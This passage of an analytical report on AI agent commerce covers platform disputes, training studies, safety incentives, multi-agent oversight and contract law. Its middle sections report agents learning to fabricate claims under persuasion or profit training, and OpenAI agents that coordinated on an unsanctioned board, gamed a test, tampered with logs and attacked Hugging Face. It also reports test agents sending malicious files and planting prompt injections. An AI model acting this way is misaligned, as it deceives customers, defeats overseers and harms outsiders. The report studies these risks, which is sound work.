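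Platforms object on security grounds. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says it keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. Perplexity also faces a proposed class action, filed on 27 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Comet sent the company the full addresses of pages people visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. The allegation covers browsing without the assistant, and no court has ruled on it.

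Security is a strong reason to make agents identify themselves and use limited permissions, like those planned in the Personal Agent Protocol, but a weaker reason to exclude agents that do both. Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block, so assistants have a reason to hide unless platforms promise to admit those that follow the rules.

A shop has to pay to serve every page an agent opens, and agents may open many pages without looking at an advertisement. The district court accepted that Amazon had lost at least $5,000 in a year, but that threshold is far too low to show whether agents are a serious expense for a company of Amazon's size. If they are, Amazon could charge them. The lost advertising income probably matters more, and Perplexity made it central to its defence, writing that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertisements. A shop that loses this income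 might raise its prices or the fees it charges sellers, so shoppers might not keep everything they gained from avoiding the advertisements.

Amazon argued in court that its reputation would suffer when Comet's users missed cheaper products, lower shipping costs or faster delivery, Marketing Brew reports. It denied that missed advertising was its concern. Experiments give its argument some support, since some shopping agents stopped searching early or failed to pick the cheaper of two identical products. But Amazon's own pages mix helpful recommendations with paid ones. A fair test would compare what similar customers pay, and how often they return their purchases, with and without an agent. Amazon has much of the data for such a test, but it also has an interest in the result.

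### Shared platforms for each industry

In October 2026, the Mitsubishi Research Institute proposed a compromise between open and closed markets. It wants Japanese industries to build shared platforms for trade between companies' agents, Mynavi News reports. Each platform would run on top of general AI systems and protocols and handle matters specific to its industry, such as checking qualifications, assessing what an agent can do and following the industry's customs and laws.

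In freight, such a platform could check once that a trucking company is licensed and insured. If 200 shippers each checked 1,000 trucking companies, they would make 200,000 checks, whereas a shared platform would need only 1,200 registrations. Two companies that had never met could then trade under common rules, which would turn an open environment into what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. A specialised product could reach many customers this way without depending on one general assistant.

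The institute also sees these platforms as a way for Japan to compete with global technology companies, and it wants the government to help create early demand. Its proposal is a plan without trial results. It wants leading companies in each industry to take charge of the work, which makes sense because they know the trade and can bring in many partners. But they would then control a service that their smaller competitors need. They could set high fees, favour their own agents or refuse to register a trucking company that undercuts them, so the smaller companies would need a say in the rules before they joined.

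## How market pressure affects agents' conduct and their makers' safeguards

Companies that sell agents, or sell through them, want to win customers before their rivals do, and this could do harm in two ways. Agents that mislead people may win more business than honest ones, so companies keep and copy them. A company may also release an agent before its safeguards are ready because it fears losing customers if it waits. Researchers have studied the first effect in experiments, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from what companies disclose and do.

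### Training agents to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a different life story, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons.

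Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and their instructions told them to stay truthful. This kind of training can still increase lying if lies help a pitch to win. Let q be the share of pitches that contain an invented claim, and w the chance that such a pitch beats an honest one. Among the winning pitches, the share with an invented claim is

q² + 2q(1 − q)w

The first term covers pairs in which both pitches contain an invention, and the second covers pairs in which only one does and that pitch wins. If w is 50%, the share stays at q. If q is 2% and w is 60%, 2.4% of the winners contain an invention, and a model that copied the winners exactly would reach about 11% after ten rounds. But if customers recognize inventions and w falls below 50%, the same training makes the model more honest.

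In the experiment, the trained Llama model won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version, while Qwen won barely more than half. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with false information went from 1.7% to 4.8% as the model's win rate rose to 57.5%. The exception was false information in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

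The evidence on sales is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that the win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%. The 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% in the share of pitches that were misleading, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches in three runs, and in two of them it rated 2.54% of pitches as misleading for both the trained and untrained models. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

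Simulated customers have limits too. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer could notice a false claim when the case arrived, return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou also tested the trained Llama on real people, who preferred its descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. But these people only read the descriptions, so they could not punish a false one. When El and Zou gave the simulated customers an age, income and education instead of a life story, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average. Election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

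In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a different setting. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and had to persuade a simulated juror using a fixed list of evidence. The fixed list makes fabricated claims easier to count than in an open-ended sales pitch. The researchers rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model almost entirely for changing the juror's mind. With a sceptical juror, the final probability of conviction rose from 59% to 96%, while fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the models had not trained on.

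Honest methods such as logical argument also persuaded the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by describing acceptable methods to the model, training it on a few clean examples and subtracting points for misconduct. Teaching it to recognise fabrications alone did not reliably help. The same Qwen model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so weaknesses in its judgements could affect both results.

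Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) report in *Used Car Salesbots?* that training for profit also makes bargaining agents less honest. Even before training, agents that knew both reservation prices often misled the other side about their own, but this didn't help them. Sellers that knew the buyer's limit got only 28 to 42% of the surplus, because they conceded to buyers that opened with a low offer. Training made the agents both better at getting good deals and more deceptive. Training both sides together favoured sellers and reduced the total gain from trade.

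*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did not find this. Its 50 steps of training changed the rate of deception by only two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 steps, so the length of training may explain part of the difference.

### Copying whatever survives

Competition can change a company's agents without any retraining if the company keeps the instructions that make money and drops the rest. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and had them work on arithmetic problems. New agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents did not know how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt.

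In one market, agents were fined for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, agents earned the same for any answer but paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Accuracy there fell to 10%, though nobody wanted wrong answers, because agents that worked through the problem wrote more and went bankrupt. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the rewording rather than competition.

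Agents can also rewrite their own instructions after losing. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts by describing their abilities to a client. In a version that allowed deception, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its win rate from 12% to 56% after a single rewrite and made more false claims. One rewrite can't show what happens over many generations, though Ying and colleagues call deception "evolutionarily stable". Even before any rewriting, and with instructions that did not mention deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round contests.

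Market pressure can change an agent's behaviour even when its maker changes nothing. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models chose harmful memes more often when their economic survival was at stake, with an average increase of almost 15 percentage points. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* reports that 12.6% of 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, and that low stock multiplied the odds of such an email by 1.58.

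These are all simulations, so they don't measure the honesty of commercial agents. A company that updates its sales agent to raise the share of conversations ending in a purchase would be running a version of El and Zou's experiment on real customers. It could tell whether the agent had become less honest, but only if it checked its records of returns and complaints alongside the sales figures.

### A safeguard that doesn't pay

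The second effect is that companies may not buy safeguards that mostly benefit others. Suppose a filter that stops a firm's agent from passing on prompt injections costs $3 million a year. It saves the firm $2 million in clean-up costs and saves $5 million for the other companies its agent deals with. Society gains 2 + 5 − 3 = $4 million, but the firm loses $1 million, so a firm that looks only at its own profit won't buy the filter.

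Liability can change that decision. If the firm has to pay a share L of the harm to outsiders, the filter's value to it is

2 + 5L − 3 = 5L − 1

so the firm gains from buying the filter once L is above 20%. What matters is the share it expects to pay in practice. If the victims could recover everything in court but only one in ten can prove which agent caused the damage, L is 10% and the firm still goes without.

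Once the firm is liable, it may buy insurance. If the insurer lowers the premium by more than $1 million for firms with the filter, the filter is worth buying. An insurer that charges every firm the same premium weakens the incentive to buy it. If its policy also covers the firm's own $2 million loss, the firm would spend $3 million on the filter and save nothing.

Customers could have the same effect by bringing in more than $1 million of extra profit. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, expect this to happen because people hesitate to hand important tasks to systems they don't trust. They argue that safety has already become a competitive advantage because users notice when protections work. That is plausible for a request to approve a payment, but less plausible for the filter, which users don't see and which mostly protects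 other companies.

In the simulated shops of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, adding warrants, a form of guarantee, to a reputation system kept deception near zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or debts. The combination worked less well during a price war.

The firm in this example would refuse the filter even if it had no competitors, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Liability addresses that problem, but competition creates another. If the filter saved the firm $4 million, installing it would bring a net gain of $1 million. But if installing it delayed the launch and a rival used the delay to take business worth $2 million, the firm would lose $1 million overall. Two firms in this position would both be better off if they agreed not to launch until they had installed the filter.

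### What developers disclose

Customers can reward a safeguard only if they know about it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. Each product had to do most of a task without supervision, handle complex goals, make changes through its tools and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be public, usable without programming and suitable for general work. Finally, it needed either at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub) or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments.

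The researchers recorded 45 facts about each product, eight of them about safety. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Only four products had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, rather than of the model it runs on. Only nine of the 30 products had reported scores on capability tests, and five had any published internal safety results. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* overstates the capability data when it describes developers as sharing plenty of data on what their agents can do.

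A product may have safeguards that the index does not record. Products for businesses had the most gaps, with 66% of safety entries missing, but their makers may give customers this information privately. The index also excludes specialised products such as freight agents, and it covers only products available by the end of 2025, before Muse and dots became available.

The index also cannot show that competition caused the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft compete hard, and they published the most. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety entries. Large companies have more staff to write such documents and attract more scrutiny, so their openness may have little to do with how hard they compete.

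### Whether rivalry always weakens safety

Companies often limit their agents even when rivals could offer more, as with the narrow customer-facing agents that Reid and colleagues describe. An insurer whose agent promises cover that doesn't exist risks damage to its reputation and trouble with its regulator, so a cautious agent can be more profitable. Companies may also limit agents because agents still make things up and lose track of long tasks. If this unreliability is the main reason for caution, companies may loosen the limits as models improve.

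The leading AI developers also stopped some of their work in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares new models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments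 for several weeks.

These pauses count against the claim that competition always overrides safety, because delaying a release costs money and gives competitors time. They are also consistent with the safeguard example. The companies stopped only after outsiders had been harmed and the incidents threatened the companies' own reputations. Until then, the risk had fallen mainly on others.

Competitors also influence developers' safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its voluntary safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still paused some work that summer.

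In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported.

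Amodei's proposal fits the example in which two firms gain by waiting together. One company can admit evaluators without losing many customers, but if it slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it. Leading companies may also like an agreement that keeps others from catching up. A private agreement between competitors to delay products could raise competition-law questions, which is a reason for governments to take part.

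### When the seller pays the agent's maker

An assistant that recommends whichever inn pays its maker more does a traveller little harm if the inns suit her equally well. But suppose a quiet inn is worth $200 a night to her and a noisy one $170, and both charge $150. The quiet inn pays the maker a 5% commission, or $7.50, and the noisy one pays 15%, or $22.50. If she books the noisy inn on the assistant's recommendation, the maker earns $15 more a night and she loses $30 of benefit.

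The maker also has to consider whether she will leave. If her future bookings are worth $100 to it, recommending the noisy inn is more profitable as long as the chance of losing her is below 15%. The chance that she leaves over one mediocre booking may be small, since she may never learn that the quiet inn was available at the same price.

If the maker trains its agent on revenue per conversation, the agent can learn to favour the noisy inn without being told to, because recommendations that earn a high commission will win more often, just as persuasive made-up claims could in El and Zou's experiment. Stewart Gloster and colleagues warn that companies often reduce users' interests to measures such as engagement and completed sales, which can benefit sellers and platforms at users' expense.

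If the maker charged every inn the same percentage, it would have no reason to prefer the noisy one at the same price. But it would still earn more from a $200 room than from a $150 one, and nothing from an inn that refuses to pay. A fixed fee per booking removes the bias toward expensive rooms but not the bias against inns that don't pay, and it still rewards the maker when the traveller books a trip she would have been happier to skip. A subscription paid by the traveller avoids all three problems, provided that the maker takes no money from sellers.

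Telling her about the commission helps less than it seems to, because she still can't see what the agent would have recommended without it. An auditor could give the agent the same requests with the commission rates swapped and check whether its choices change. This would catch an agent that reads the rates before choosing, but not one that learned in training which inns pay high commissions. To catch that, the auditor would also have to compare the agent's choices with those of an agent whose maker earns nothing from the inns.

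## What no single operator can see or stop

An auditor needs the cooperation of only one company to find out whether an assistant favours inns that pay commission. A failure that involves several companies' agents is harder to investigate and correct, because each company has records of only its own part and can undo only its own actions.

### One order and four logs

Suppose a company wants eight servers. On Monday its manager signs a mandate allowing the purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, and a payment firm keeps the mandate on file. On Wednesday she realises she meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in the company's own system. On Thursday a seller's agent quotes $16,000 through an online marketplace, and the purchasing agent replies with the status "accepted". In the buyer's software, this means that the quote has arrived and is waiting for the manager, but in the seller's software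 it means that the buyer has placed an order.

The marketplace records a sale and asks for payment. The payment firm finds a valid mandate for $20,000 and pays, and the servers leave the warehouse that evening. (Reid and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which the buyer's agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days.)

On Friday the manager discovers that she has paid for servers she never approved, and all four parties check their logs:

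| Party | What its log contains | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Both limits, the agent's messages, a quote awaiting approval | How the seller's software reads "accepted" |
| Marketplace | The quote, the reply, the sale, the request for payment | Either agent's instructions, the buyer's limits |
| Seller | Its agent's instructions, its lowest price, the order, the dispatch | The buyer's limits, the approval still pending |
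| Payment firm | The $20,000 mandate, the $16,000 payment | The negotiation, Wednesday's correction |

The buyer's log suggests that someone else made a mistake. The other three logs show an ordinary sale. Anyone who had all four could quickly see that "accepted" had two meanings and that the new limit never reached the payment firm. But the logs may use different reference numbers for the same order, and they contain secrets such as the seller's lowest price. The buyer also can't check that the seller's log is complete and unaltered. The marketplace sees every message between the agents, but the word "accepted" looks the same whichever meaning it has.

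Reversing the order is no easier. The manager can switch off her agent, but the servers are already on a lorry. The payment firm may be able to return the money, but then the seller has neither the servers nor the payment until the servers come back. The marketplace can cancel its record of the sale, but that doesn't move the servers or the money. The seller can recall the lorry, but it may already have turned away another customer or ordered new stock. They all have to cooperate to undo the order, and they will probably disagree about who should pay for the transport.

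### Who caused it and who allowed it

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that companies use to govern agents, and find that all four become harder to carry out when agents interact. One is attribution, working out whose actions produced an outcome. It can fail because part of the record is missing, or because the record is complete but nobody can tell which step was decisive. Sometimes there is no decisive step, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. The server order is an example, because the company would not have lost any money if both sides had used "accepted" in the same way, if the payment firm had received the new limit, or if a person had confirmed the sale. Better logs would show all three causes, but would not make any one of them decisive.

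Attribution also has to connect an agent to its principal. This fails if several people's agents log in through one shared account, or if one agent serves a whole department and nobody records whose request it is carrying out. A company can fix both problems internally, but in an open environment no authority issues identities to every agent, so a dishonest agent can cheat in a deal and return under another name.

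Authorisation, the practice of ensuring that an agent acts with its principal's permission, failed in the server order because the permission changed and the change was not passed on. The manager did everything her own system required. Reid and colleagues point out that a change made mid-task has to interrupt the agent, because a check at the start is not enough. Between companies, the change also has to reach everyone who relies on the old permission, and the manager may not know who they all are. Delegation makes this worse, because if the purchasing agent has started other agents to handle parts of the job, those agents can keep running after the company shuts down the first one.

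### More messages than anyone can read

Oversight means that the people responsible for an agent can see what it is doing, understand it and step in. If a company runs 40 purchasing agents and each sends 30 messages an hour, that makes 1,200 messages. An employee who needs 30 seconds for each can read only 120 an hour. She could look only at the agents' requests for approval, but Reid and colleagues warn that people who approve many requests come to trust the system too much and eventually approve by reflex. Over time, they may no longer know the work well enough to notice a mistake.

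Even a message that someone reads may not explain why an agent made a decision. The reasons can be spread over several agents' records, and the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what it does. Reid and colleagues also expect agents that deal with each other for a long time to develop abbreviations and conventions that people cannot follow. Agents could do this without trying to hide anything, because shorter messages work better.

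A company can't see some problems, however carefully it watches its own agents. Suppose a seller's software misreads "accepted" in messages from 300 different buyers. Each buyer sees one strange order and may put it down to bad luck. The marketplace sees 300 sales that look normal, then an unusual number of complaints if the buyers report the problem. To find the pattern early, someone would have to combine records from many companies that have no duty to share them.

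### Why passing every test is not enough

Evaluation, the last of the four practices, checks whether a system is fit for its purpose. Companies might test whether the purchasing agent places orders above its limit, whether the seller's agent ships goods without an acceptance, and whether the payment firm's software pays more than a mandate allows. In the server order, all three would pass, but the failure came from the connections between them, which no test covered.

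Testing every combination of agents and payment firms is possible in principle but would take a very large number of orders. If 50 buyers' agents can deal with 50 sellers' agents through any of five payment firms, there are 50 × 50 × 5 = 12,500 combinations. A language model may also respond differently to the same message each time, so one successful order is weak evidence that a combination is reliable. If a combination fails once in 1,000 orders, the chance that n test orders all succeed is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 3,000 orders. Testing every combination that thoroughly would take more than 37 million orders, and an update to one buyer's agent would mean retesting 250 combinations. A well-chosen sample would find the common faults with far fewer orders, particularly if many of the agents run on the same few models.

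Lack of access is harder to overcome than cost. Neither the buyer nor the seller can obtain a copy of the other's agent, a problem Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap. The buyer can build an imitation seller to test against, but its engineers would probably give "accepted" the meaning they are used to, so the test would pass even if the real seller's agent used the word differently.

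Test results also go out of date as the market changes. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that a company tests against a handful of others. Six months later, it might compete for the same few reservations with dozens of agents whose tactics did not exist when the company wrote the test.

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety tests for agents and rated their coverage of multi-agent risks as high. In nine of the tests, the danger came from agents interacting. But 34 of the 40 ran in isolated, simplified settings, and the only one on live systems tested whether web agents resist prompt injection. They also found that more realistic tests consistently report more unsafe behaviour than simpler tests of similar risks, so agents that rarely fail in a simplified market may fail more often in a real one.

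The companies that make the models face a similar limit. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that wide use of AI systems can create a "collective capability" that nobody can predict by examining the model. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, still want developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. But they argue that these tests can't detect a failure that appears only when thousands of copies interact.

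### Moltbook

Moltbook, a message board on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days and that by 31 January they were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026). Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion with crustacean symbols and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

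Security researchers soon attributed much of this to people. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Reid and colleagues add that anyone could edit an existing post without logging in, so a post could change after a company had checked it for planted instructions.

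Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, used the timing of agents' posts to try to estimate how much people had directed them. The agents' software, OpenClaw, wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give well over 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between. Li interprets scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. None of the six viral topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

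These percentages are rough because one long gap has a large effect on the score. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two weeks scores 0, but a single 44-hour interruption raises its score to about 1. Moltbook went offline for about that long at the start of February, so the result depends heavily on how the calculation treats such gaps. However, irregular posters came back first after the shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again, which gives Li's interpretation some support.

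A regular schedule doesn't show that an agent's opinions are its own, either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to praise a cryptocurrency, then leave the agent alone for a month, and its timing would look autonomous. The paper also found that people got around the site's checks to run spam and prompt injection campaigns. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public records alone can't show how much human prompting was involved.

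Most of the activity was also shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. The novelty faded, and by autumn the most popular threads were about technical subjects such as software bugs and access permissions, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. Meta had bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

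Moltbook is still the largest known gathering of agents with different owners. Its operator could take the site offline, and did, but couldn't reliably tell agents from people, or one owner with 88 agents from 88 owners. A marketplace with the same weakness could suspend all trade after a fraud, but it would struggle to find out who had committed it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved coordination between agents, although they all had the same operator. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking skills, each in its own supposedly isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study risks from AI. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents worked together through an unsanctioned message board.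 Within four hours they developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some of them tried to tamper with logs.

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, which would take one person about 583 hours to read at 30 seconds each. It also found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

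OpenAI ran all of these agents and had the authority to read their logs and stop them. The incident therefore shows coordination that an overseer failed to detect, not what happens in a market without one. In some ways a market would be harder to watch, because no company could read all the messages even after an attack. But cooperation on this scale is less likely between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, because they have opposing goals. These agents were all taking the same test, so a discovery by one was useful to the rest. The attempts to tamper with logs matter in a market too, because a company that relies on its agent's log in a dispute has to show that the agent couldn't have changed it.

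### Hacking tests on the live internet

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in which agents had access to the live internet. Over 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people and organisations. They occurred in ten runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

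Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. The institute had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents therefore did not break out of its test environment, and the 8% figure does not indicate how often an ordinary shopping or office agent would do such things.

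The institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, states that the attempts failed and that, to the institute's knowledge, they caused no real-world harm. It leaves open how far the model recognised that its targets were real. The outsiders were still exposed to a risk they had not agreed to. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had taken place between 25 and 28 July. Someone who received one of the files during that time could not check the agent's logs or switch it off, and might not have known that the sender was a machine.

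Some agents also left accounts and other materials online that later agents could reuse. This can connect two runs that a tester treats as separate, even though the agents never exchange a message. The same could happen in trade if one company's agent leaves an account open or leaves a file on a public site, and another company's agent finds it.

### Predictions about large groups of agents

Some researchers expect groups of agents to do things that no member could do alone. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues identified seven risk factors for systems with many advanced agents, including that a group may come to act as if it had goals of its own. Reid and colleagues describe a related warning from Tomašev and colleagues that specialised agents could become dangerous together even if each passes the usual safety tests. For example, one might find weaknesses in software while another writes code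 and a third raises money. A developer that tests each agent separately for dangerous abilities would find none that crosses its threshold.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that success could reinforce itself, because an agent that bargains well earns money that can buy the computing power to bargain even better. Experiments support the first step, since stronger models did get better prices. But this continues only if money buys an advantage that competitors can't buy. As long as anyone can rent the best models, a richer company gains less from its wealth than the argument assumes, though it could still pay for more computing time or build its own system.

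The evidence for such collective effects comes mostly from simulations. Reid and colleagues cite work by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions without central direction and developed biases as a group. Reid and colleagues add that agents shaping or capturing the infrastructure they share has "not yet been observed at scale". They give one small, harmless example from AI Village, where agents built a public page where outside agents could contact them and listed themselves in public directories of agents.

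Reid and colleagues published their report on 10 August, about two weeks before METR released its count of the messages on the secret board. The board, which 1,200 agents used for days, is arguably a fairly large piece of shared infrastructure that the agents built themselves. It still falls far short of the predictions, because one company ran all the agents and no outside business depended on the board. Capturing a market would mean controlling something that other people's agents need, such as a directory or a reputation system, and keeping control when its owners tried to take it back.

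Experts take multi-agent risks seriously but rate some other AI risks as more severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Multi-agent risk was one of the 24, but the five that the panel considered most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. Even assuming practical safeguards are in place, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was above 5% for every one of the 24 risks.

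Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe covers events as different as more than a million deaths and a loss of more than $100 billion. According to Reid and colleagues, the share price crash of May 2010 temporarily wiped out about $1 trillion, so a market failure could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone if prices did not recover. The experts answered before Moltbook opened and before the incidents of July 2026, either of which might have changed their estimates.

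## Who is legally responsible for what agents agree

A dental clinic's agent has to buy 20,000 disposable gloves and may spend up to $1,500. A supplier's agent offers boxes of 1,000 gloves at $60 each, the usual price for that many, and the clinic's agent orders 20 boxes for $1,200. But the supplier's agent had misread the stock list and set the price to match. Each box holds only 100 gloves and should cost $6, so the clinic has paid $1,200 for gloves worth $120. Nobody at either company saw the messages before the payment was made.

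### Whether the agents made a contract

In the United States, two agents can make a contract without human review. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14, as enacted in Ohio (Trellis, *Section 1306.13*), lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract solely because electronic agents made it, as long as each agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

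In these statutes, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person's review. In ordinary agency law, an agent is a person or company that owes duties to its principal and may have to pay if it exceeds its authority. The clinic's software can't pay anyone, so the law has to attribute the software's actions to somebody who can.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, does this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The law treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. The parties can agree in advance who an agent's message is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to whoever uses the system to send it, even if the result was unexpected. A court can identify that person by looking at who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The order is therefore attributed to the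 clinic, and the claim about the box to the supplier. However, a model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it.

The clinic may prefer to enforce the contract. If "1,000 gloves per box" is one of its terms, the supplier promised 20,000 gloves, delivered 2,000 and owes the rest or a refund. But the order form might list only "20 boxes" and the product code for the small box, and the supplier's standard terms might exclude anything its agent wrote in the chat. The clinic would then have to argue that a false statement misled it into buying. In common-law countries, a buyer who relied on a seller's false statement about the goods can usually cancel, even if the seller believed the statement.

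### When nobody said anything false

Suppose instead that the supplier's agent correctly described a box of 100 gloves and asked $60 for it, and the clinic's agent misread 100 as 1,000. The clinic would have to rely on the law of mistake, under which relief is much harder to get. The leading case on mistakes in contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

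Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it, using a program that followed prices elsewhere. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update that program, which stopped placing new orders. Six days later, so few orders were left that the exchange's software classified two customers as no longer able to cover their loans and automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price available.

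That price came from a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running when the exchange had too few orders to copy. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

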